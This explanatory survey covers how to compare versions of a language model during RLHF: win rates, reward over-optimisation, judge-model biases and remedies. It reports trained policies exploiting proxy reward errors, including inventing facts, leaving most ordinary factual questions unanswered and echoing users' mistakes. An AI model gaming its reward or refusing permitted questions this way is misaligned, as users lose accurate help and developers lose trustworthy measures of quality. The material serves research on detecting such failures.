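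*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how cyclic preferences can skew a comparison. In it, a judge always prefers output A to B, B to C and C to A, and two identical versions each write A, B and C equally often. If their sampling is linked so that the first version writes A when the second writes B, B when it writes C, and C when it writes A, the first version wins every comparison. If the link is reversed, it loses every one. When the versions sample independently, the result is even, as it should be for identical versions. Independent sampling is therefore the safer default for head-to-head comparisons.

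### Picking the best of many checkpoints

A developer who tests many checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest win rate will usually overestimate how good it is, because the winner tends to be both good and lucky on the test prompts.

Suppose ten checkpoints are all exactly as good as the starting model, and each faces it on 200 prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten win rates will average 55.4%, an apparent lead of 38 Elo points. The chance that at least one checkpoint looks significantly better than the starting model is 22%. With 100 checkpoints, the highest win rate will average about 59%. This bias is smaller, but still present, when all the checkpoints answer the same prompts and face the same opposing outputs, because their errors are then positively correlated.

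Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes the bias, because luck in the first test does not affect the second. In a study of online reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues set aside 128 prompts that training had not used, 64 for choosing a checkpoint and 64 for testing the choice. The candidates in each of three training runs were the starting model and the checkpoints at steps 10, 50 and 250. A judge model scored outputs individually from 1 to 10.

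The researchers selected a checkpoint 72 times, using different sampling methods and sample sizes. They checked these selections by estimating each candidate's quality from 64 outputs per test prompt. In 71 cases, the selected checkpoint was also the best on the test prompts. In the other case, it fell short of the best by an estimated 0.151 marks, nearly half the 0.317 to 0.350 marks gained over a whole training run.

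This is a good record, but the task was fairly easy. The 72 selections reused the same three runs, and each had only four widely spaced candidates. The same judge also marked both sets of prompts. Separate prompts protect against luck, but if the judge overrates some kind of answer, it will do so on both sets.

Zhang and colleagues' main aim was to make such comparisons cheaper. If the starting model and a checkpoint write exactly the same answer, its mark cancels out of the difference between them, so nobody needs to pay for it. Identical answers are rare when two versions sample separately. The team therefore sampled an answer from the starting model and let the checkpoint reuse it with a probability of:

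min(1, checkpoint's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of it)

When the checkpoint didn't reuse the answer, it drew a new one from those it was more likely than the starting model to write. This procedure leaves the checkpoint's overall mix of answers unchanged.

Linking the answers also reduced the noise in the comparison, so eight answers per prompt from each version met a precision target that required 16 with independent sampling. The total cost fell by 46–51%. The savings from cancelled marks were largest early in training. With 16 answers per prompt, 60–80% of the marks were unnecessary for comparing the starting model with step 10, but only 6–7% were unnecessary for comparing it with step 250, because the versions had become less similar.

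The team's precision figures treat the prompts and the judge's marks as fixed. Drawing more answers to the same 64 prompts reduces sampling noise but can't show how the checkpoints would compare on other prompts. The method also requires a separate mark for each output. With head-to-head verdicts, linking the answers can change the result itself, as it does for the two identical versions in the cycle.

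## Do rankings of versions reveal over-optimisation?

A tester who saves checkpoints throughout a training run can measure each one's win rate and plot it alongside the proxy reward. Where the two curves diverge, the reward no longer predicts what people prefer. This method can detect over-optimisation, but it shows more easily that a reward model has become unreliable than that a policy has got worse. It also doesn't identify the cause.

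### Reading the two curves

The horizontal axis can show training steps or KL divergence. Training steps are useful for deciding when to stop a run. KL divergence is better for comparing runs with different KL penalties, because a strongly penalised policy needs more steps to move the same distance from its starting point.

A reward score and a win rate have different units, so the tester first converts the reward into a predicted win rate with the Bradley–Terry formula. Three patterns are common:

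| Proxy reward | Win rate | Likely explanation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The outputs are improving | The raters and the reward model share a bias, such as a taste for length |
| Rises | Stalls | The extra reward comes from the reward model's errors | The win rate is near its ceiling, the real gains are too small to detect, or the reward comes from different prompts |
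| Rises | Falls | Over-optimisation | Chance, a change in the raters' standards, or a length limit that cuts off the later checkpoints' outputs |

Win rates approach a ceiling when the anchor is weak. If a checkpoint already beats the starting model 95% of the time, a further one-point gain in reward raises its win rate only to 98%. A stronger anchor, such as an earlier checkpoint from the same run, leaves the win rate more room to rise as the model improves.

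In the landlord example, suppose the tester also has three earlier checkpoints and compares each with the starting model on the same 200 prompts:

| Training step | Reward lead over starting model | Predicted win rate | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 57% | 56% |
| 200 | 0.6 | 65% | 60% |
| 300 | 0.8 | 69% | 56% |
| 400 | 1.0 | 73% | 50.5% |

Each measured win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The gap of 5 points at step 200 could easily be chance, but the gap of 13 points at step 300 is 3.7 standard errors, so by then the reward model's scores for this policy are clearly inaccurate.

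The evidence that the emails got worse is weaker. The win rate fell by 9.5 points between steps 200 and 400, but both figures are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is about 5 points if the errors are independent. The fall is just short of the usual threshold for significance. The 60% is also the highest of four results, so luck probably inflated it. To settle the matter, the tester could compare the checkpoints from steps 200 and 400 directly on new prompts. If the true gap is as large as it looks, about 200 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting it. (The same problem made it hard to tell whether PPO had declined in Dai and colleagues' tournament.)

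### Labellers saw summaries improve and then get worse

The clearest human evidence of over-optimisation comes from OpenAI's summarisation project. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty. With a weaker penalty, a policy could be optimised further for the reward. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

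With light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more. With heavier optimisation, their preference fell well below the reward model's prediction, and eventually summaries that the reward model scored higher were less likely to win. The experiment included a policy with a KL divergence of 250, compared with 18 and 14 for the project's final policies.

Each point on this curve is a separately trained policy, so some of the variation may come from differences between training runs. But every policy was compared with the same human-written summaries, so the variation can't come from a change of baseline.

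Optimising for ROUGE, a much simpler reward, caused the same problem. ROUGE scores a summary by how much of its wording matches a reference summary. When the team used best-of-n sampling to choose summaries with high ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models they tested. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models but only about 50% of pairs from the RLHF policies, which is no better than guessing. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of pairs from the RLHF policies.

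The team trained the next version of the reward model on roughly 65,000 comparisons, about 12,000 of which involved policies trained against the old version. The new reward model could therefore learn from the kind of summary that the old one had rewarded.

### Why Anthropic's reward model predicted too much progress

In 2022 Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare checkpoints from their final RLHF runs. The workers' choices showed significant improvement over the starting model, but considerably less than the reward model had predicted.

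It would be tempting to blame the whole gap on the policy exploiting the reward model. To find out how much other causes contributed, the team calculated the checkpoints' Elo scores in four ways:

| Measurement | Replies used | What determines the Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prediction | New replies to stored conversations | Average reward |
| Average reward on live replies | Replies from the workers' conversations | Average reward |
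| Reward model's choices | Replies from the workers' conversations | Which reply in each pair has the higher reward |
| Workers' choices | Replies from the workers' conversations | Which reply in each pair the worker preferred |

Each row differs from the one above it in only one way, so the change in Elo between neighbouring rows isolates one possible cause.

The simple prediction and the average reward on live replies differ only in whether the conversations are stored or live. As described earlier, this difference explained much of the overestimate.

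Comparing versions by which outputs the reward model prefers, instead of by average reward, tests whether the size of its scores was misleading even though their order was right. The switch made little difference.

The last step compares the reward model's choices with the workers' choices on the same replies. Exploitation could explain only the gap that remains here, and some of that gap may be ordinary inconsistency. For example, if one checkpoint leads by 0.4 points on every pair, the reward model ranks it higher every time, but those scores predict that people will pick it only 60% of the time.

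A tester can avoid the largest of these problems with almost no extra work by scoring the same outputs that the raters compare. If the scores and comparisons come from different conversations, the two curves may diverge for that reason alone.

### A cheaper check with a second reward model

Bai and colleagues called crowdworker comparisons of checkpoints a "rigorous" way to study over-optimisation, but such comparisons are slow and expensive. As a cheaper alternative, described earlier, they trained the policy against one reward model and checked it with a second trained on different comparisons, and the two scores eventually diverged.

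A simple model shows what this check can detect:

training score = quality + shared error + first model's own error

second score = quality + shared error + second model's own error

Training raises every part of the training score, including the first model's own error and the error it shares with the second model. It shouldn't raise the second model's own error, so a growing gap between the two scores shows that the policy is exploiting the first model's own error. But the shared error cancels out of the gap because it appears in both scores. If the training score rises by 2 points and the second score by 1.4, about 0.6 points of the apparent progress came from errors peculiar to the first model. The other 1.4 could be better writing, or longer writing that both models overrate.

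The two reward models are likely to share errors, because both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers judging the same kinds of conversation. If those workers tended to reward long answers, both models would learn to score long answers highly.

The team repeated the test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and scored each policy with second reward models of all seven sizes. Larger reward models were more robust to over-optimisation. When small policies trained against equally small reward models, the second reward model with 52 billion parameters eventually gave their outputs low scores.

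The check is most useful for deciding when to pay for human comparisons. If the scores diverge, the developer has good reason to stop and bring in raters. People still need to compare some outputs even if the scores don't diverge.

### Simulated raters can hide the problem

Replacing human raters with a language model makes it affordable to test many checkpoints, but the simulated raters may behave differently from people. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared feedback from crowdworkers, a pool of 13 simulated raters, and GPT-4 with a single prompt. The pool used several language models and prompts, and the researchers flipped 25% of its verdicts at random during training to imitate human inconsistency.

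For each source, they trained reward models on its preferences and optimised against them with PPO, best-of-n sampling and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n outputs. They then measured win rates against OpenAI's Davinci003, using the same kind of rater that supplied the training preferences.

When crowdworkers judged the outputs, the win rate rose with the proxy reward up to a point and then fell. The simulated pool produced the same pattern. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate never declined, so a developer relying on it would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. Its ranking of the methods was also wrong, with best-of-n sampling from 1,024 candidates far ahead of PPO. With human feedback, PPO won 55.1% of comparisons with Davinci003 and best-of-n sampling won 50.7%.

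GPT-4's individual verdicts agreed with people about 65% of the time, nearly the same as the 66% rate at which an extra human rater agreed with the majority of three others. The important difference was that GPT-4 was much more consistent. Variability, measured as the average error of one verdict against a majority of three from the same source, was 0.35 for crowdworkers, 0.43 for the noisy pool and 0.10 for GPT-4.

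Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels make a reward model less accurate, which gives the policy more errors to exploit. In their simulation, randomly flipped labels accounted for most of the over-optimisation. If they are right, GPT-4's flat result was accurate for a policy trained on GPT-4's own consistent preferences but shouldn't be applied to one trained on human preferences.

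GPT-4 also labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so this test couldn't show where its preferences differ from people's. The policy trained with GPT-4's labels still did decently in a separate test, where crowdworkers preferred its outputs to Davinci003's 50% of the time, compared with 44% for the supervised starting model and 55% for the policy trained on human preferences.

The experiment used fairly simple, single-turn instructions and one 7-billion-parameter starting model. Each human win rate came from 805 instructions, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the overall shape of the curves is better evidence than any single drop.

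### When there is no separate reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model, so a developer can't plot an ordinary proxy reward. Win rates can still show whether more training makes the policy worse.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of three sizes, from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. For each method and size, they used seven settings for how far the policy could move from its starting point, giving 63 combinations. GPT-4 compared the outputs with the dataset's human-written summaries at the end of training and at four earlier checkpoints.

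With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as policies moved further from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence. When the settings allowed a lot of movement, policies often reached their best win rate after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

Developers would have had trouble seeing this without the comparisons. A DPO policy implies a reward of its own:

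implied reward = β log(π / π_start)

The implied reward uses the same log ratio as the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues measured how often this reward was higher for the preferred output in a pair. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO, the correlation was weak and arose only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss did not predict the win rate any better.

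A policy can minimise the DPO loss on its training data and still get worse. Suppose the data contains two outputs, A and B, and raters have preferred each of them once. If the starting model gives them equal probabilities, the loss is lowest when the policy does too. A policy that writes A and B half the time each meets this condition, but so does one that writes each of them 1% of the time and an output that no rater has seen the other 98% of the time. Comparing the two policies' outputs would reveal the difference, even though their loss is the same.

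Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fitted about as well, however. The results therefore suggest that win rates rise and then fall as KL divergence grows, but they don't show that the formula is correct. The win rates also come from GPT-4's judgments rather than people's.

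### Stopping when quality falls

Once win rates fall, a developer can stop the run and keep the best checkpoint. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automates this for platforms where many customers share the same computers. It stops a training job when the job's evaluation score, which could be a win rate, falls twice in a row, then saves the best checkpoint and frees the hardware.

On a workload of mostly RLHF jobs, 98.3% of the jobs the rule stopped were over-optimising. It caught 99.3% of the over-optimising jobs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy RLHF ones. A rule that stopped jobs when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of over-optimising jobs and wrongly stopped 24.7% of healthy ones.

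However, the researchers simulated all of these training jobs. They drew each over-optimising job's score as a curve that peaked 55–75% of the way through training and then fell, while healthy jobs' scores rose steadily with some noise. They therefore tested the rule on a pattern they had built into the data. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is on records from real training runs.

The simulation is more informative about the effect of noise. When the standard deviation of the evaluation noise was 0.05, 91% of the stopped jobs were over-optimising and the rule wrongly stopped 7% of healthy ones. At 0.12, these figures worsened to 81% and 14%. A win rate from only 100 comparisons has a standard error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

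Evaluating jobs every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating them every 30% saved less than 1%. A developer with a fixed budget for comparisons has to choose between testing more checkpoints and testing each one more precisely.

The simulated jobs didn't include runs in which quality levels off and stays flat. In such a run, if measurement errors are independent, any three successive results have a one in six chance of being in descending order. Over six evaluations, about as many as EvalStop's default schedule allows, the chance of two falls in a row is 52%. Stopping a flat run does little harm, but the developer might wrongly conclude that training had begun to make the model worse.

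### Training a new reward model and starting again

A developer can also retrain the reward model on the latest policy's outputs and start again. In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested whether such data helps. They trained two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each, one with comparisons from their original models only and the other with an equal mixture of comparisons from the original models, best-of-n sampling and RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data, so the improvement didn't come from having more comparisons.

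Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of iterated RLHF. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxy reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of outputs for 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the better output in each pair, and the team trained a new proxy.

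The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive at similar divergences. The best results came from training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from the supervised model. Most variants gained little after the third round, and all still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

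Restarting mattered because over-optimised policies were hard to repair. When the team continued training the latest policy, that policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Blending the policy's parameters with those of its starting point helped on average but didn't repair the worst runs. Developers who plan several rounds should therefore compare checkpoints before each new round and keep the earlier versions.

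Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards on unseen instructions. Late in each round, the two distributions moved apart again, even where their averages were fairly close. A win rate is also an average, so it can stay high while a minority of outputs get much worse. These results come from small models and a simulated judge, so the number of useful rounds may differ with human judges and larger models.

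### Auditing the reward during training

An October 2026 study offers recent evidence of a reward that rises while quality stalls, and tests a way to prevent it. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama policies, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, against proxy reward models built on the same two families. The gold reward was the average score from two larger reward models. After putting all the scores on a common scale, the researchers measured how much of the proxy's gain the gold reward failed to support:

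unsupported share = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

If the proxy reward rises by 2 units and the gold reward by 1.2, the unsupported share is 40%. After 600 training steps, this share ranged from 41% to 66% across the four pairings of policy and proxy. The proxy reward was still rising, but the gold reward had levelled off without falling. The team attributes the lack of a fall to the KL penalty, and the gold reward did fall slightly in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty.

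The two curves alone don't show what the policies had learned, so the team asked the policies about made-up laws, novels and companies. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97–100% of cases, up from 83–95% before reinforcement learning. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so far less often, but they left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

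Comparing the two proxies' scores would not have revealed another error. Neither proxy gave noticeably lower scores to answers that repeated a user's mistaken suggestion, though the gold reward for those answers was much lower. The proxies came from different model families but were trained on the same comparisons.

To reduce the unsupported reward, the researchers audited a random share of outputs during training. An audited output received its gold reward instead of its proxy reward, minus a penalty if the proxy reward exceeded the gold reward by more than a set tolerance. They varied the audit frequency and the penalty size together to keep the expected penalty constant. For example, an output overrated by 0.4 units more than the tolerance might have a 20% chance of a 2-point penalty or a 2% chance of a 20-point penalty, both of which average 0.4 points.

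Auditing creates a measurement problem, because the gold reward is now part of what the policy trains on. It can no longer serve as an independent test of quality. Wang and colleagues therefore ranked the final policies by their win rate against the supervised starting model on 300 prompts, with two Gemma 4 models as judges:

| Training method | Share of outputs audited | Fine per unit over the tolerance | Win rate |
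|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | None | 66.6% |
| Rare, severe audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Intermediate audits | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Frequent, mild audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Gold reward throughout | 100% | None | 75.7% |

The win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. The researchers think rare fines worked poorly in part because they were so large that a few outputs dominated each training update. More frequent audits also give the policy more gold rewards to learn from, but auditing 5% of outputs without fines raised the win rate only to 68.0%.

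Rare, severe audits cut the unsupported share of the reward from 41% to 20% but raised the win rate by only 0.6 points. The separate ranking was necessary because a developer who watched only the gap between proxy and gold rewards would have thought the problem was half solved.

Two common remedies did worse than no audits. Penalising length reduced the win rate to 60.4%, and training on the lower of two proxy scores reduced it to 61.4%. A developer who looked only at the reward might have thought either remedy sensible.

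Each Gemma judge gave the same result for audit frequency when used alone. On a sample of pairs, Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with them 86% and 88% of the time when it reached a clear verdict. But all of these judges are language models, and the team didn't ask people to rank the policies.

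## Can a language model do the ranking instead of people?

A judge model can compare thousands of pairs of outputs in the time a labeller takes to compare a few dozen, which is why many recent evaluations use one. It can make most of the comparisons when two versions clearly differ in quality and its errors don't favour either version. But neighbouring checkpoints rarely differ clearly, and a judge that resembles the reward model may favour whichever checkpoint has trained longer.

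### How a judge model compares two outputs

The judge's prompt contains the user's request, both outputs and an instruction to pick the better one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues also let the judge choose a tie in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

Judges often favour an output because of where it appears, so the tester asks about each pair twice, with the order swapped. The two verdicts can conflict, and the tester needs a rule for that. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge preferred the same output both times. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* used a looser rule:

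| Verdict in one order | Verdict in the other | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | New version | Win | Win |
| New version | Tie | Tie | Win |
| New version | Old version | Tie | Tie |

Under either rule, a judge that always picks the first output produces only ties and a win rate of 50%. Its bias makes the comparisons uninformative but doesn't favor either version. Asking once in random order, as with human raters, takes fewer judgments, but the bias then evens out only over many prompts.

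The tester then checks the judge against people on a sample of pairs. In a typical example, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of dialogue about dementia care, collected three human votes on each of 400 pairs. Its judge matched the human majority on 81.3% of them.

An agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge's errors favour one version. Suppose people rate 100 of the landlord pairs, with no ties, and the judge agrees with them on 80. If the judge picks each version in 10 of the other 20 pairs, its win rate for the sample matches the human one. If it picks the late checkpoint in 15 and the starting model in 5, it overstates the checkpoint's win rate by 10 percentage points. The tester could subtract those 10 points from the judge's win rate on the remaining prompts, but the correction has a standard error of about 4.4 points because it comes from only 100 pairs.

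### How often judges agree with people

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They used roughly 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from members of the public. The result did much to gain acceptance for judge models, but the agreement rate depends on how one treats ties. *MindTailor* (2026) gives the study's rate of agreement among people as about 81% without ties and 63% with them.

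Ties still cause most disagreements. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the disagreements between two of them, one had called a tie and the other had chosen one of the answers.

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) found the same thing with two recent judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 150 comparisons of research ideas. It measured how often two raters gave exactly the same verdict and how often they at least avoided picking opposite sides:

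| Raters | Same verdict | Not opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 44.0% | 90.0% |
| A person and GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.7% | 90.0% |
| A person and Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.0% | 92.7% |
| The two judges | 82.0% | 93.3% |

The judges seem to agree with people more than people agree with each other, though the human figure is uncertain, with an interval from 30% to 58%. A more basic problem is that such comparisons can mislead when researchers measure a judge's agreement with the pooled verdict of several people but measure human agreement between two individuals, as they often do. A pooled verdict is less noisy than one person's, so it is easier to match.

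Suppose every rater, human or model, reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two people then agree on 68% of pairs. A model agrees with the majority of three people on 74% of pairs, so it looks better than a person even though it is equally accurate.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) corrected for this with a matched human baseline and other controls. People then did better than the judges overall on all three benchmarks it examined, including one on summaries of computer code. Some of the judges' apparent wins had been on items that people disagreed about.

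A fair test of a language model judge measures how closely it and each human rater agree with the same remaining raters. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) did this with 150 responses that its three authors had rated for harm without knowing which model wrote them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judge's agreement with the average of two authors was 0.786, and the third author's was 0.807. The judge also rated some kinds of response as less harmful than the authors did, so the study used its ratings to track changes during training and did not rely on the absolute scores.

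*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* offers the most direct comparison for two versions of one model. The human win rates given earlier came from three non-experts, who compared 150 pairs of outputs blind in this May 2026 study. Four judge models compared the same pairs:

| Majority verdict | Trained policy wins | Ties | Starting model wins | Win rate, ties as half | Win rate without ties |
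|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76 | 61 | 13 | 71.0% | 85.4% |
| Judge models | 95 | 35 | 20 | 75.0% | 82.6% |

The human majority and the judges' majority both clearly preferred the trained policy, so a developer choosing between these two versions would have made the same decision using either one. The size of the lead is less certain because it depends on how ties are counted. The lead is larger among the judges if ties count as half a win, but larger among the people if ties are left out, because the judges picked a winner in some comparisons that the people had called ties, and those wins went to both versions.

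A person who calls a tie has decided that neither output is clearly better, but some of the model judges' ties are pairs on which a judge picked the output in the same position both times, even though the order had been swapped. If the developer wants to know how many users would notice the improvement, the human figures are more useful.

### Asking the same judge again

A judge can also give different verdicts on identical inputs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges. For each of 29 questions, each judge compared the same two answers 50 times, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Including tests of scoring, temperature and wording, the study collected over 10,000 judgements.

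The flip rate is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 14% but varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while eight of the 29 questions had flip rates above 20% with each judge. The highest was 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because a tie counts as a third verdict.

The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the flip rate. On a question with a flip rate of 20% and no ties, it is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%.

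Taking a majority vote over several runs makes a judge's verdicts more consistent. A single verdict matched the judge's own 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90% and 11 runs to 95%. But on the 15 questions with average flip rates of at least 10%, the judges needed 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't always enough for 95%.

A majority vote over repeated runs gives a stable verdict mainly when the runs already largely agree. If runs are independent and 20% of them go against the usual verdict, the majority of 11 runs will go against it only about 1% of the time. If 45% go against it, the majority will still do so 37% of the time.

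"Wrong" here means different from the judge's usual verdict, because nobody asked people to judge these pairs. If a judge usually prefers the worse output, taking 11 votes makes it choose that output more reliably. A tester who wants a win rate will generally get more from extra calls by using them on new prompts.

Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But when Yagubyan reworded the judge's prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Testers should therefore finalize the wording of the judge's prompt before they see any results.

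Both judges were small and dated by 2026, so newer ones may be more consistent. The pairs were also deliberately close in quality, with both answers averaging more than 9 out of 10. This makes them a hard test, but a fairly realistic one for comparing checkpoints from the same training run.

### Changing the judge

In a July 2026 audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang examined what happens when a tester replaces the judge but keeps the outputs the same. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, four successive releases of MiniMax and two other models for reference as judges, scoring each against known verdicts in four datasets.

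No judge was best on all four datasets. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to fool judges, with 90.0% accuracy. MiniMax-M2.7 led on PandaLM with 85.7%, and mimo-v2-pro led on a sample of Chatbot Arena votes with 74.2%. Newer releases weren't reliably better either. No MiniMax release differed significantly from the one before it, and among the Qwen models only the step from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters made a significant difference.

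Better judges were less sensitive to the order of the outputs. On LLMBar, swapping the two outputs changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen model's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. The newest MiniMax release had the 14.7% rate.

A developer who tracks a model over months therefore can't directly compare win rates from different judges. If the March checkpoint beat the anchor 55% of the time with one judge and the June checkpoint beat it 60% of the time with another, the five-point difference could come entirely from the change of judge. The developer can fix this by keeping the March outputs and having the new judge compare them with the anchor's too.

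Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues sampled verdicts repeatedly from the smallest Qwen model and took the majority. The majority verdict's accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between errors in the Qwen juries was at least 0.94, so later votes mostly repeated the first. Mixing different models also improved accuracy less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

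Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) report a similar limit with a much larger panel in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* The majority vote of 17 judges disagreed with the recorded human preference on about 34% of Chatbot Arena items. Some of this mismatch is ordinary human disagreement, since each preference may be one visitor's opinion. But they warn that models with overlapping training data can agree for the same wrong reason, so a unanimous panel may give false confidence.

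### Do inconsistent verdicts matter between neighbouring checkpoints?

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that critics overstate the problem of inconsistent judgments. When two texts are almost equally good, a judge should pick each about half the time, and its reversals do little harm to a ranking of many texts.

The argument against flip rates is that they count every reversed verdict equally, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model a reversal matters more when the gap in strength between the two texts is larger. If the texts differ in strength by Δ, reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood of the results by exactly Δ. With a gap of 0.1, the better text should win only 52.5% of the time, so a reversal is hardly evidence of anything. With a gap of 3, it should win 95% of the time, so a reversal probably means that the judge has made a mistake.

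In a simulation, every judge agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs, and the judges differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The ranking got worse as more of the errors fell on widely separated pairs.

Six judge models then ranked 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict when the two texts were swapped for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings had similar correlations with the human ranking, 0.676 and 0.691. Across all the judges and both sets of texts, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on widely separated pairs, but only 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. These last two correlations rest on 12 data points, and the texts weren't outputs from versions of a model.

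The reply is persuasive for a ranking of 200 texts, where many wide gaps between texts keep the order stable. A tester comparing two neighbouring checkpoints has only one small gap to measure. The argument may still help there, depending on whether the judge's errors are random or consistent.

Random errors do average out, at a price. If the judge reverses a share e of verdicts at random, the win rate it reports is:

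reported win rate = 50% + (true win rate − 50%) × (1 − 2e)

With e at 14%, a true win rate of 55% is measured as 53.6%. The better checkpoint still comes out ahead on average, but the number of comparisons needed to detect its lead nearly doubles, from about 780 to about 1,500. So far Brocai and Becker are right, if the tester can supply the extra prompts.

A judge model's consistent errors don't average out. Suppose two checkpoints write equally good outputs on 160 of 200 prompts, and the judge picks the longer output in 60% of these near-ties. If the later checkpoint always writes the longer output, it wins 96 of those 160 comparisons. If the other 40 split evenly, its overall win rate is 58%, whereas people who ignored length would put it at 50%. Using more prompts would make the judge's estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 50%.

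Brocai and Becker say that a judge which ranks distant pairs well but decides close ones by length is much better than a judge with the opposite faults. That is true for a large ranking, but the first judge may be the more dangerous of the two for neighbouring checkpoints, because almost every pair is close. They accept that close pairs matter more when the systems being ranked perform similarly.

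Such pairs can be hard to judge. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that any difference in quality came only from random sampling. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of these pairs and favoured whichever answer came first in another 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent on 24%. Under the strict rule, over a third of GPT-4's comparisons would have become ties, a sensible result for two answers from the same model.

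### Length and familiar style

Swapping the order of the outputs deals with position bias, but not with a judge's preference for longer answers. Zheng and colleagues tested this preference by adding a reworded copy of each list to 23 answers that contained lists, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues still found a bias towards padded answers in 2026, though it was much weaker in the MiniMax models than in the smallest Qwen model.

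The best-known correction was made to AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Developers could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced AlpacaEval 2, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

The method resembles the adjustment that Stiennon and colleagues made for human raters. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, AlpacaEval 2 fits a logistic regression for each model that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. It then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

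That correlation covers many models, and the correction can still fail for a particular pair. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction needs both long and short answers from each model. In the landlord example, the late checkpoint's emails are about three times as long as the starting model's. If that is true on every prompt, the data contain no comparisons at equal length, and the corrected figure is a guess about emails the checkpoint never wrote. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. One remedy is to ask each version for some shorter or longer answers, so that the lengths overlap.

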